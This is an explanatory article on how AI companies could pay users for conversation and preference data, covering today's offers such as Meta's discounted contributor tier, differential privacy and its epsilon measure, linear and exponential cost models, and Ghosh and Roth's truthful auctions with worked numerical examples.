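# Paying people for AI training data under differential privacy

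## How user data is bought for AI training today, and the ideas a better scheme needs

Paying people for AI training data under differential privacy is a proposed way for AI companies to buy the conversations and judgements of their users. It combines differential privacy with mechanism design. Differential privacy, which computer scientists have developed since 2006, measures how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies the rules of auctions, purchases and votes in which participants know things that the organiser does not. In the combined scheme, each person states how much money they would need to accept a loss of privacy. The buyer then decides how much privacy loss to buy from each person, adds enough random noise to stay within that amount, and sets payments so that people do best by answering honestly.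 Researchers have published schemes of this kind since 2011.

AI developers want two kinds of data from users. Conversations show what people ask for and where a model fails them. Preference labels record which of two model answers a person thinks is better, and developers use them to train models to give answers people like. Users differ in how much they mind sharing this data. A hobbyist may not care who reads her code, but a contractor working on a client's unreleased product may care a great deal, as may anyone who has asked a chatbot about an illness.

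### What companies offer now

Meta puts the most explicit price on user data. On 5 August 2026 it released Muse Code, a coding agent, and a new language model, Muse Spark 1.2. Developers who call the model from their own programs pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public list of model prices, noted the rates that day: $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 for customers who let Meta use their traffic to improve its products. Sharing data therefore cuts the input price by a factor of 12.5 and the output price by a factor of about 21, which is close to the figure in MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026).

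According to *Models*, Meta's documentation for the service, the two versions are the same checkpoint (trained model). A customer on this "contributor tier" therefore gets what a standard customer gets, and the whole price difference pays for permission to train on prompts and replies.

Meta has kept the offer but has not extended it to all its models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page for the next version, lists the same two pairs of prices, and LLMReference's *Meta Model API*, a price tracker, still listed the contributor version on 10 November 2026. The older Muse Spark 1.1 has no contributor rate, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026). Muse Wonder, a stronger model that Meta launched on 12 October, also seems to have none, since ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists only a standard price of $4 and $20.

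The discount implies a price for the data. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, so take 30 input tokens for every output token and a customer who uses 31 million tokens in all:

- Standard tier: 30 × $1.25 + 1 × $4.25 = $41.75
- Contributor tier: 30 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.20 = $3.20

In *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, the investor Tunguz puts the discount at 92% on input tokens and 95% on output tokens. With this mix of the two, the customer saves $38.55, or $1.24 per million tokens.

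That figure is probably too high for real agents. An agent resends most of its session at every step, and Meta charges much less for cached tokens, meaning text its servers have recently processed. Cached tokens cost $0.15 per million on the standard tier of Muse Spark 1.3 and $0.002 on the contributor tier. If nine tenths of the input is cached, the bills fall to $12.05 and $0.55, and the implied price of the data falls to about $0.37 per million tokens. The figure also depends on what else the customer could buy. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reported that on 9 November Meta released a cheaper model, Muse Ember, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 input tokens. The same uncached traffic would cost $3.50 on Ember. If Meta doesn't train on Ember traffic, a customer who finds Ember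 good enough saves only 30 cents by sending the 31 million tokens to Spark's contributor tier instead.

Muse Code subscriptions start in contributor mode, whereas developers who pay by the token have to choose the contributor version by name, according to Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a profile of the product last checked on 12 October. Subscribers who switch the mode off keep their future content out of training. The French site Le Recul reports in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that Muse Wonder Full, Meta's strongest model, is available only by subscription, at $50 or $200 a month, and that these plans also permit training on the subscriber's code unless the subscriber objects.

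Tunguz writes that no other model provider currently offers such an open barter on its API, the interface through which developers' programs call a model. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it gave developers who shared their API traffic free daily tokens, up to a million on its large models and ten million on its small ones. Neon, a phone app that became popular in September 2025, paid users to record their calls and sold the recordings to AI firms. It paid 30 cents a minute for calls to other Neon users and 15 cents a minute for calls to anyone else, up to $30 a day. The company took the service offline within days, after TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

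Many companies pay nothing for the user data they train on. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of people who use its Copilot coding assistant on the Free plan or the paid Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts the Business and Enterprise plans. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gives opt-out instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI, which include most of the chatbots that people in the West use.

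In all of these arrangements the company gets access to the data, and where it pays, it pays by volume. Meta's price depends on the number of tokens and Neon's depended on minutes, so a page of boilerplate earns as much as a page of medical history of the same length. Sellers may also hand over data they never meant to sell. Vercel, a cloud company that resells the Muse models, warns customers that an agent can read terminal output, generated files and neighbouring directories, so Meta may receive more than the developer knowingly submits. It advises them to keep client code, personal data, secrets and anything under a confidentiality agreement off the contributor tier.

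Some terms restrict the buyer. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* covers companies that share the traffic of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic stores the data for up to two years and does not link what it trains on to other customer information. A company can leave at any time, but Anthropic still keeps the earlier data for up to two years. The setting applies to every member of an organisation, so an administrator decides for colleagues, who learn of the decision when it is made or later. Such restrictions limit who holds the data and for how long, but not what a model can disclose after training on it, and language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Meta's documentation for the contributor tier includes a price and a permission, but no limit on what a later model may reveal about the contributor. Neither side has a unit for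 measuring privacy, so a seller who accepts the discount cannot work out how much they have sold.

### Differential privacy as the unit

Differential privacy supplies a unit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take a computation M that turns a dataset into some output: a count, an average or a trained model. M has to involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different outputs. Now take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

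Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The two datasets are interchangeable in the formula, so one person's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the person's data has no influence on the output, which protects them completely but makes their data worthless to a buyer. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.1 one person's data can change any probability by at most about 10%.

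The size of ε is easier to understand from how much it lets an outsider's beliefs change. Suppose Ana's record in a dataset includes whether she has a certain illness, and an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that she has it, which is odds of 1 to 9. After the insurer sees the output of a differentially private computation on the dataset, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probability of that output if Ana is ill to its probability if she is not. If her illness affects only her own record, this ratio is between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 1 it is at most 2.72, so the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23.2%.

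| Privacy loss ε | Largest factor e^ε | Insurer's highest possible estimate | Insurer's lowest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% | 0.07% |

The table shows worst cases, and a typical output moves the insurer's estimate less. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 0.1 the insurer learns almost nothing about Ana from her participation, but at ε = 5 the guarantee allows it to become nearly certain.

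Privacy losses also add up. If a buyer runs one computation on Ana's data at ε = 0.5 and another at ε = 0.3, her total loss is at most 0.8. A buyer can therefore purchase a set amount of ε, use it across several computations, and stop when it runs out.

The standard way to make a published number differentially private is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has mean zero and a probability density at x proportional to exp(−|x|/b). A larger scale b spreads the noise more widely. Suppose 420 of 1,000 users answer yes to a yes-or-no question. One person can change this count by at most 1. If the buyer publishes the count plus Laplace noise of scale b = 1/ε, the density of any published value z is proportional to exp(−ε|z − 420|) on the real data, and to exp(−ε|z − 419|) if Ana's yes is missing. The distances from z to 420 and to 419 differ by at most 1, so the two densities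 differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

The same formula determines the accuracy. Laplace noise stays within 3b of zero 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the scale b is 10, so the published count is usually within 30 of the truth. In a group of 1,000, that puts the share of people who said yes within three percentage points, which is about the margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll of that size without added noise. At ε = 1 the count is usually within three. The noise does not depend on how many people take part, so it affects the result less in a large group than in a small one. An error of 30 in a group of 50 would make the answer useless.

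In this version, called central differential privacy, the buyer holds the raw answers and adds noise to what it computes from them. When the buyer trains a model, it adds the noise to the repeated adjustments that make up the training, and the output is the finished model. This limits what outsiders can learn from the output, but it gives no protection from the buyer, whose staff can read the raw data.

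Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's data before the buyer sees it. For a yes-or-no question, Ana's phone can report her true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1 it reports the true answer 73% of the time. The two chances, 73% and 27%, have a ratio of 2.72, which again matches the definition. The buyer cannot tell whether Ana's report is true, but it knows how often phones flip answers and can correct the total for that.

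Local privacy makes the count less accurate. With 1,000 people at ε = 1, the corrected local count has a standard deviation of about 30 people, compared with 1.4 for the central count. With a million people, the local figure grows to about 960 while the central one stays at 1.4. A buyer who promises local privacy therefore needs many more sellers, or a larger ε from each, to learn the same thing, but sellers no longer have to trust the buyer with their data.

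### Private costs and honest reports

ε lets the parties agree on how much privacy they are trading. The price is harder to agree on, because the same ε costs one person more than another. A person's privacy sensitivity, written c, is the cost to them, in money, of one unit of privacy loss. Suppose Ana's is $3 and Ben's is $5. Nobody else knows either figure, and experiments on what people charge for their data suggest that people may be unsure even of their own. Economists call this private information. A buyer who needs it has to ask, and people have a reason to misreport it.

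Suppose a buyer needs data from one of the two, at ε = 1. The obvious procedure is to ask each for a price and buy from the cheaper at that price. But Ana gains nothing if she asks for $3, which only compensates her for the privacy loss, so each seller has a reason to set a price partly by guessing what the other will ask. If Ana expects Ben to ask for $5, she will ask for $4.90 and gain $1.90 if she makes the sale. If Ben then asks for $4.50, the buyer gets his data, although Ana minds the loss less.

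The buyer can remove this guesswork by still buying from whoever asks for less, but paying that person the amount the other one asked for. William Vickrey worked out this idea for auctions in 1961. Ana's request now only affects whether she sells, and Ben's request sets how much she would receive. If Ben asks for $5, Ana receives $5 for any request below that, a gain of $2, and nothing for a request above it. If Ben asks for $2, Ana loses the sale by asking for her true cost of $3. She could win it only by asking for less than $2, and she would then receive $2 for something that costs her $3. Whatever Ben asks for, Ana can't do better than asking for $3, and the same reasoning applies to him.

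A scheme with this property is called truthful, or incentive compatible, because nobody gains by misstating their sensitivity. The purchase also meets the participation constraint, or individual rationality, meaning nobody ends up worse off by taking part. The losing seller gives up no data and gets no money, and the winner receives at least their asking price.

To get an honest request from Ana, the buyer pays her $5 for a loss that costs her $3. Economists call the extra $2 an information rent, which the buyer pays because it doesn't know her cost. The buyer can reduce this rent by setting a limit in advance, say $4. Ana would then receive $4 and still have no reason to lie, because her request doesn't affect the limit. But if both sellers have costs above $4, the buyer gets no data. Whether the limit is worth setting depends on how common people with costs above $4 are, so the buyer needs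 to know something about how sensitivities are distributed in the population, though not any individual's sensitivity.

Meta's contributor tier is a posted price, the same take-it-or-leave-it offer to everyone. It is trivially truthful, because nobody reports anything, but it ignores how much people differ in their reluctance to share data. A hobbyist who would have shared her code for free gets the same discount as a developer whom it only just persuaded. Someone slightly more reluctant shares nothing, though they might well have sold a little data at a small ε. Training on user data by default without pay has a worse flaw. Users who mind the loss of privacy but never notice the opt-out setting get nothing in return, which violates the participation constraint.

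### The scheme in five steps

Different people can have different privacy losses within one computation. The definition stays the same, except that the factor for person i is e^(ε_i), where ε_i is that person's own ε. The buyer can therefore impose larger privacy losses on people who mind them less. In the following scheme, Ana and Ben are part of a larger group who answer a yes-or-no question.

1. **Report.** The buyer publishes its rules, including the payment schedule, and each person then states a sensitivity. The rules have to come first, or nobody could check that honesty is their best course. Ana reports $3 per unit of ε and Ben reports $5. In the simplest form of the scheme the answers themselves are verifiable data, which a person can withhold but cannot falsify.

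2. **Choice of ε.** The buyer sets each person's privacy loss from the reports. People who report a higher sensitivity get a smaller ε, possibly zero. Say that a report of $3 leads to ε = 0.5 and a report of $5 to ε = 0.1.

3. **Noise.** The buyer adds up the answers, giving each a weight, and adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the total. An answer with weight w can move the total by at most w, so the privacy loss of the person who gave it is w/10. Ana's answer therefore gets a weight of 5 and Ben's a weight of 1.

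4. **Payment.** Ana's loss costs her $3 × 0.5 = $1.50 and Ben's costs him $5 × 0.1 = $0.50, and the participation constraint requires the buyer to pay at least that much. For Ana it is not enough. If she claimed to be as sensitive as Ben, she would receive his $0.50 for a loss that costs her only $0.30, and come out $0.20 ahead. The buyer has to leave her at least as well off when she is honest, so it must pay her $1.70 or more. At $1.70 Ben has no wish to imitate her, since a loss of 0.5 would cost him $2.50.

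5. **Release.** The buyer publishes or uses the noisy total. Nothing that anyone later does with that total can raise Ana's or Ben's privacy loss, as long as they do not go back to the raw answers. Under central differential privacy the buyer still has those answers, and each new computation on them adds to the loss. It must therefore either delete them or buy more ε.

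## How a privacy loss is turned into a cost in money

Ana's cost of $1.50 came from the standard model, in which a person's cost is c × ε, their sensitivity times the privacy loss they accept. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010), the first study of markets for differentially private data, derived this model from the definition of differential privacy. The derivation also shows where the model stops working.

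### From probabilities to dollars

Ana minds ε only because of what might happen after the buyer publishes its result, such as a higher insurance premium or a lost client. Differential privacy limits how much her data can change the chances of these events, as long as her data affects them only through the published result. Ghosh and Roth give the examples of being refused health insurance and getting phone calls during dinner.

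Suppose that without Ana's data there is a 1% chance that an insurer will charge her $300 more, so her expected harm is $3. If she takes part, the chance is at most e^ε × 1%, and her expected harm is at most e^ε × $3. Taking part costs her at most the difference, (e^ε − 1) × $3, which is about $3 × ε when ε is small.

So c is Ana's baseline, the harm she expects if she stays out. The cost of selling her data therefore depends on how exposed she already is, and a harm that is impossible without her data remains impossible if she sells it.

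The baseline must include only harms that could follow from the published result. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) point out in *Differential Privacy* that a person who also counted the risk of an asteroid impact would ask for an absurd price. This condition also excludes some real dangers, such as Neon's security hole. If a thief steals the raw answers from the buyer's servers, the harm doesn't come through the published result, and neither ε nor the payment covers it.

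### Where the linear model fails

The approximation holds only while ε is small. The factor e^ε − 1 is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, 1.72 at ε = 1 and about 2,980 at ε = 8, a level that private training of models can reach. For Ana, the two formulas give these costs:

| Privacy loss ε | Linear cost, c × ε | (e^ε − 1) × c | Most that Ana can really lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.30 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| 1 | $3.00 | $5.15 | $5.15 |
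| 3 | $9.00 | $57.26 | $57.26 |
| 8 | $24.00 | $8,940 | $297 |

The last column differs because a probability can't exceed 1. Ana's expected loss is $3 if she doesn't take part, and it can't exceed $300, the cost of the worst outcome, so taking part can add at most $297. At ε = 8, the linear model's payment is too low by a factor of up to 12, and the exponential formula's is too high by a factor of 30.

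One number per person is then no longer enough to work out the cost. Suppose Carla also has a baseline of $3, but hers comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $300,000. At ε = 0.1 her cost is the same as Ana's. At ε = 8 her chance of that loss can rise to 3%, which costs her $8,940, compared with $297 for Ana. A buyer who knows only that both have c = $3 cannot tell whose cost is higher.

Ghosh and Roth stay within the safe range by considering only ε below 1. They also allow other cost formulas, including the exponential one and a quadratic one, c × ε². Their results require only that people's costs rank in the same order at every level of privacy loss. If Ben minds a loss of 0.1 more than Ana does, he must also mind a loss of 0.5 more than she does. Experiments are needed to test whether real people's costs fit even this pattern.

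The linear model also makes repeated sales look simpler than they are. Under it, Ana can sell ε = 0.5 and then ε = 0.3 for $1.50 and $0.90, the same $2.40 she would ask for a single sale of 0.8. Under the exponential formula, the two sales cost $1.95 and $1.05, or $3.00 in total, if both start from a baseline of $3, but a single sale of 0.8 costs $3.68. The 68-cent difference arises because the first sale may have raised her expected harm to $4.95, and the second sale multiplies that higher figure. A buyer who returns to the same person should therefore expect to pay more for each unit of ε.

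Differential privacy guarantees almost nothing when ε is very large. Hsu and colleagues describe a program that publishes one person's full record 99% of the time if that person is in the dataset, and a random record if not. With a million possible records, this program satisfies differential privacy at ε = 14.

### When the real loss is smaller than ε

The derivation shows that Ana could lose at most c × ε, but the standard model assumes she loses exactly that much. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object that ε describes the most revealing output a computation could produce, and that output may be very unlikely. They therefore assume only that the cost is between zero and c × ε.

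*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) describes a program that publishes a noisy total of everyone's yes-or-no answers except Ana's. It also publishes a noisy copy of Ana's answer, but only if that total comes out at zero. Her ε is the ε of the noisy copy, even though the program will practically never publish anything about her if hundreds of other people said yes.

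If c × ε is only an upper bound on a person's loss, a buyer who pays that amount still leaves nobody worse off, so the participation constraint holds, but people may gain by misreporting their costs. Suppose that Ana's cost of $3 in the purchase where she competes with Ben is such a bound, and that Ben asks for $2. If the computation will reveal so little that she expects to lose only 50 cents, she gains $1.50 by asking for less than $2 and selling at Ben's price. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao note that the truthfulness of Ghosh and Roth's auctions depends on c × ε being the exact loss. Ana could report her true expected cost instead, but she would have to know it, and it depends on the buyer's computation and on other people's answers.

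Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky get around this by giving people another reason to be honest. In one of their examples, a publisher asks readers which of its magazines they like best, and each reader receives a free copy of the magazine they name. If the wrong magazine is worth $2 less to a reader, a lie costs the reader $2 and saves at most c × ε in lost privacy. At ε = 0.1, everyone with a sensitivity below $20 does best to tell the truth. With more readers, the publisher can add more noise, and at ε = 0.01 the limit rises to $200. Readers above the limit may lie, but differential privacy still protects them. The method needs only an upper bound on the cost of lost privacy, but the buyer has to offer something that, unlike cash, is worth more to the seller if the seller answers honestly.

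*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) lets the cost depend on the result that the buyer actually releases. If that result was about equally likely whatever Ana had reported, it costs her almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people vote, two thirds of them for the same candidate, and the organiser adds noise at ε = 0.1 and announces only the winner. The chance that Ana's vote changes the announcement is far below one in a trillion, so the announcement reveals practically nothing about her. Under the linear model, her cost would still be the full c × 0.1.

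Even when the result depends on Ana, its effects partly cancel. When a count of 420 yes answers is published with noise at ε = 0.1, about half of the possible published values make it look more likely that Ana said yes, and nearly half make it look less likely. An outsider's odds move by 10% in the worst case, but by about half a percent on average, after increases and decreases offset each other. If cost follows this average, it shrinks with the square of ε, so a buyer who halves ε owes a quarter as much, instead of half as much under the linear model. Buying a little privacy from each of many people then becomes much cheaper.

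Averages are a poor guide when a small change in belief has a large effect. For example, a job applicant who drops one place in a ranking may lose the job. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and reply that applicants rarely know the cut-off, so to them a small change in belief is only a small change in the chance of rejection. This reply fails when the cut-off is public, as when a lender requires a certain credit score. Nissim and Xiao point out in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that the worst-case bound c × ε covers such harm.

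*Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?* (Xiao, 2011) had proposed a different average, mutual information, which measures how much the output tells an outsider about a person's data. If the outsider thinks Ana is equally likely to answer yes or no, and her phone reports her answer truthfully 73% of the time (local privacy at ε = 1), the report reveals 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit if the phone always reported truthfully.

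Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky show a problem with using mutual information to measure privacy loss. Alice asks Bob whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread, and she thinks the two equally likely. Bob reveals 1 bit if he tells the truth and none if he answers at random. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in either case and cannot tell the two strategies apart, so it is strange to say that Bob loses privacy under only one of them. Chen and colleagues add that mutual information counts every bit equally, although people care more about the first digit of their salary than the last. A buyer also could not easily use mutual information as a unit, since the price would depend on what outsiders believed beforehand. Xiao later replaced it with a measure that does not depend on prior beliefs.

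In *Persuasive Privacy*, Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026) propose that the party releasing the data first define the harm it wants to prevent, such as someone being able to place a salary within a range of a given width. They then measure how much the release improves an outsider's best guess. Ordinary ε-differential privacy is a special case of this approach. A buyer could price a harm that sellers understand, but if sellers feared different harms, they would be selling different goods and the buyer could no longer compare their prices.

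The linear model is the most practical choice for buying verifiable data at small ε. Its payments fall short of people's losses by at most a few percent, and the price is easy to calculate. The buyer overpays for computations that reveal less than their ε allows. The buyer also should not treat the reported sensitivities as exact costs.

### Choosing ε from the price of harm

The same reasoning can set ε. Hsu and colleagues noticed that researchers had been testing private algorithms with values from 0.01 to 7, often without giving a reason. They propose using a budget to choose ε. A buyer with a fixed budget pays each of N people (e^ε − 1) × E, where E is the largest baseline harm that anyone in the group expects. A larger ε means less noise but higher payments, so the buyer looks for values of N and ε that are both accurate enough and affordable. Everyone gets the same amount because payments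 matched to each person's E could reveal private facts. The amount is based on the largest E because a payment that was too low for some people would drive them away and bias the sample.

In their main example the buyer wants to estimate what share of a population has some trait, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, for $30,000. Their formulas give about 20,000 people at ε = 0.0083. The budget comes to $1.53 each, which is enough if E is no more than about $182. They then estimate E for four kinds of data by multiplying the cost of a feared event by its chance of happening anyway:

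| Data | Feared event | Chance without taking part | Baseline harm E | Payment per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking habits | Premium rises by $1,274 | 20% | $254.80 | $2.13 | $41,900 |
| Student records | Pay cut of $12,500 | 0.1% | $12.50 | 10 cents | $2,060 |
| Anonymous social accounts | Exposure, at $100,000 | 0.001% | $1.00 | 0.8 cents | $164 |
| Film ratings | Disclosure, at $2,500 | 0.01% | $0.25 | 0.2 cents | $41 |

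Only the smoking study exceeds the budget, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that the buyer cannot run it. This result comes from their cautious formulas, which require far more people than a pollster would use. A random sample of 1,000 people at ε = 0.1 keeps the error within five points about 98% of the time. Each smoker would then receive $26.80, for a total of $26,800. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that better statistics would lower the numbers.

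Their method can also make a private study look cheaper than one without noise. A study of film ratings without noise needs only 115 people, but each of them risks full disclosure. If the chance of that is 1 in 500, fair compensation is $5 each, or $575 in total, compared with about $40 for the private study. The comparison depends on guesses, since Hsu and colleagues assume both the 1 in 500 chance and the chances in the table. It also leaves out payment for people's time, and the private study's compensation of a fifth of a cent each is too little to persuade people to fill in a form.

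In a larger example, the buyer wants answers to 10,000 questions about 870,000 people's film ratings. The method gives ε = 2.3 and a payment of $2.24 per person. Under the linear model, the payment would be 58 cents.

Organisations often choose ε by looking at accuracy. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes US Census Bureau researchers on an early use of differential privacy, in which a practitioner plotted privacy loss against accuracy. The resulting ε was "far higher than those envisioned by the creators of differential privacy".

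Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that critics are wrong to blame differential privacy for the difficulty of choosing ε, because privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method. The risk depends on who receives the information and what else they know. Methods that seem to avoid the problem, such as removing names, have failed badly. ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Cyffers considers ε useful mainly for its order of magnitude and for comparing algorithms.

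Cyffers also argues that a large ε can still protect people when there are many possible answers. A yes-or-no survey in which people report the truth 75% of the time has ε = ln 3, or 1.1. If people instead report one of 3,790 emoji, the same 75% corresponds to ε = 9.3. But the emoji report reveals more to an outsider who knows nothing in advance, raising their chance of guessing correctly from 0.03% to 75%, compared with 50% to 75% for the yes-or-no answer. Someone who would be hurt if others learned their emoji should charge far more for that report than for a yes-or-no answer.

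A price per unit of privacy loss (ε) means little unless the buyer states whether ε covers one message, one day or everything a person ever contributes. Apple's first system, for example, allowed a privacy loss of 16 per day, so a person's total could reach 160 after ten days.

Cyffers's argument also applies to the economic method, which replaces the problem of choosing ε with that of estimating E. To estimate E, someone must judge how likely a leak is and what it would cost, which is the judgement Cyffers considers hard. Hsu and colleagues make it on everyone's behalf. In an auction, the sellers make it themselves. They know more about their own lives but may know less about what a published result can reveal.

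## The first truthful auctions for private data

Ghosh and Roth presented their auctions at a conference in June 2011. One is for a buyer who needs a certain accuracy and wants to pay as little as possible, and the other is for a buyer with a fixed budget who wants the most accurate result possible.

In both, the buyer wants to know how many of n people would truthfully answer yes to a question, such as whether they have a certain illness. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a survey of the field, calls this the sensitive surveyor's problem and explains why a single posted price does not solve it. Only people who value their privacy at less than the price would sell, and they may differ from the rest. If ill people value their privacy more than healthy people do, the count will be too low.

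The buyer can verify people's answers, for example because a hospital already holds them or a blood sample can confirm them. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that being able to spot false answers easily is also enough, because the buyer can then refuse to pay for them. People can therefore lie only about their sensitivity c. The buyer knows nothing about how sensitivities are distributed, so it has no basis for setting a price limit in advance.

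### Why every seller can have the same ε

Suppose the buyer uses the answers of k of the n people. It adds up those answers, adds (n − k)/2 as a guess for everyone else, and adds Laplace noise of scale n − k. The guess is off by at most (n − k)/2, however much the other people differ from the sellers. The noise stays within 1.1 times its scale two thirds of the time, so the result is within 1.6(n − k) of the true count at least that often, which is the accuracy standard Ghosh and Roth use. At the more usual 95%, the factor would be 3.5. One answer can change the sum by at most 1, so each seller's privacy loss is ε = 1/(n − k).

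With 1,000 people and 900 sellers, ε is 0.01 and the error is at most 160 two thirds of the time. Ghosh and Roth prove that no other method can do much better. Their proof works as follows for a buyer who wants an error below 25 in the same group:

1. Suppose that more than 100 people have an ε below 0.01. At least half of them have the same answer, say no.
2. Change 50 of those answers to yes. The true count rises by 50.
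3. Each change alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.01, so all 50 together alter it by at most e^0.5, or 1.65.
4. Before the change, the result was within 25 of the old count at least two thirds of the time. After the change it must still land there at least 40% of the time.
5. Any result within 25 of the old count is more than 25 away from the new one, so the buyer now misses its target more than a third of the time.

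A buyer who wants this accuracy must therefore buy an ε of at least 0.01 from at least 900 people. This holds regardless of prices or honesty.

So the buyer loses only a constant factor by offering everyone the same deal, and its problem becomes a procurement auction for identical units. Each unit is the right to use one person's answer at ε = 1/(n − k), and the buyer needs k of them. With n = 1,000, buying from 900 people at ε = 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 160, whereas the proof only rules out errors below 25. To guarantee 25 with this method, the buyer has to buy from 985 people at ε = 0.067.

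Ghosh and Roth argue that taking a small random sample doesn't free the buyer from paying the people left out. Everyone who might have been sampled loses some privacy, because their answer could have affected the result. The loss is small, but the participation constraint requires the buyer to compensate each of them for it.

### Buying a fixed accuracy

A buyer first works out how many people it needs to reach its accuracy target. To come within 50 of the true count in a group of 1,000, it divides 50 by 1.6 and finds that it can leave out 31 people. It then buys from the 969 people with the lowest sensitivities, at ε = 1/31, and pays each of them what that privacy loss would cost the 970th person. The purchase from Ana and Ben followed the same rule, with one winner instead of 969.

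Suppose the sensitivities run from one cent to $10 in steps of one cent. The 970th person's sensitivity is $9.70, so each seller receives $9.70/31, or 31.3 cents, and the buyer pays $303 in total. The sellers' losses total only about $152, and the rest of the payment is information rent.

Reporting honestly is best for the same reason as it was for Ana and Ben. A person with a sensitivity of $9.90 could be selected by claiming $5, but would then receive 31.3 cents for a privacy loss that costs them 31.9 cents.

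The price depends on some of the most reluctant people in the group. If the top 5% had sensitivities of $1,000, the 970th person would be one of them, and the buyer would have to pay each seller $32.26, or about $31,000 in total, for the same accuracy.

### Buying with a fixed budget

The Vickrey rule can exceed the buyer's budget. Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend and ten people have sensitivities of $1, $2 and so on up to $10. If the buyer knew the sensitivities, it could buy from the first seven at ε = 1/3 and pay exactly their costs, $9.33 in total. Under the Vickrey rule, it would have to pay each of them the eighth person's cost of $2.67, or $18.67 in total.

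Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, solved this problem for ordinary goods. The buyer sorts the sellers by cost and finds the largest number k for which the k-th seller's cost is no more than an equal share of the budget, B/k. Private data adds a complication, since each seller's cost depends on how many others sell. With more sellers, the buyer adds less noise, so every seller has a larger ε. Ghosh and Roth's fixed-budget auction, which they call FairQuery, therefore looks for the largest k that satisfies

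c_k / (n − k) ≤ B / k,

where c_k is the k-th lowest sensitivity. For the ten people the test gives:

| Number of sellers k | ε for each seller | Cost to the k-th person | Equal share of $10 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | $0.67 | $2.50 | yes |
| 5 | 1/5 | $1.00 | $2.00 | yes |
| 6 | 1/4 | $1.50 | $1.67 | yes |
| 7 | 1/3 | $2.33 | $1.43 | no |
| 8 | 1/2 | $4.00 | $1.25 | no |

The buyer buys from six people at ε = 1/4. It pays each of them the smaller of an equal share of the budget, $10/6 = $1.67, and the seventh person's cost for the same privacy loss, $7/4 = $1.75. Each seller therefore receives $1.67, and the buyer spends the whole $10. The sixth person has a net gain of 17 cents, and the first, whose loss costs 25 cents, has a net gain of $1.42. The other four people receive nothing.

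### Why lying does not pay in the budget auction

If the sixth person reports less than $6, nothing changes, because she is still among the six and neither the equal share nor the seventh person's cost depends on her report. If she reports more, nothing changes until her report exceeds the equal share of $6.67, at which point she sells nothing and loses her 17 cents. For every seller, a false report either leaves ε and the payment unchanged or prevents the sale.

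The seventh person can get in only by reporting less than $6. She then takes the sixth person's place, and he becomes the next in line. The payment falls to his cost, $6/4 = $1.50. Her cost is $7/4 = $1.75, so she is 25 cents worse off than if she had been honest.

The second amount in the payment rule is there to stop her. Suppose the budget is $12. The buyer still buys from six people, and the equal share is $2. If the buyer always paid that share, the seventh person could claim $5.50, take the sixth person's place and receive $2 for a loss that costs her $1.75. Under the actual rule, she would receive only $1.50. As a result, the buyer doesn't always spend its whole budget. With $12 and honest reports, it pays six people $1.75 each and keeps $1.50.

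The equal share also matters for honesty. With a budget of $15, the seventh person narrowly fails the test, since her cost of $2.33 is above the equal share of $2.14. If she claims $6.20, she passes, and the buyer buys from seven people. She would gain if she were paid the eighth person's cost of $2.67, but the equal share limits her payment to $2.14, so she loses 19 cents. Ghosh and Roth's proof overlooks this case because it assumes that the next person in line never has a higher cost than the liar. Their result still holds, because anyone who fails the test honestly has a cost above the equal share.

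### How accurate the result is

With ten people, the result is useless. The buyer adds up six answers, adds 2 for the other four people, and adds noise of scale 4. The error is at most 6.4 people two thirds of the time, but a buyer could pay nothing, always guess five, and never be off by more than five.

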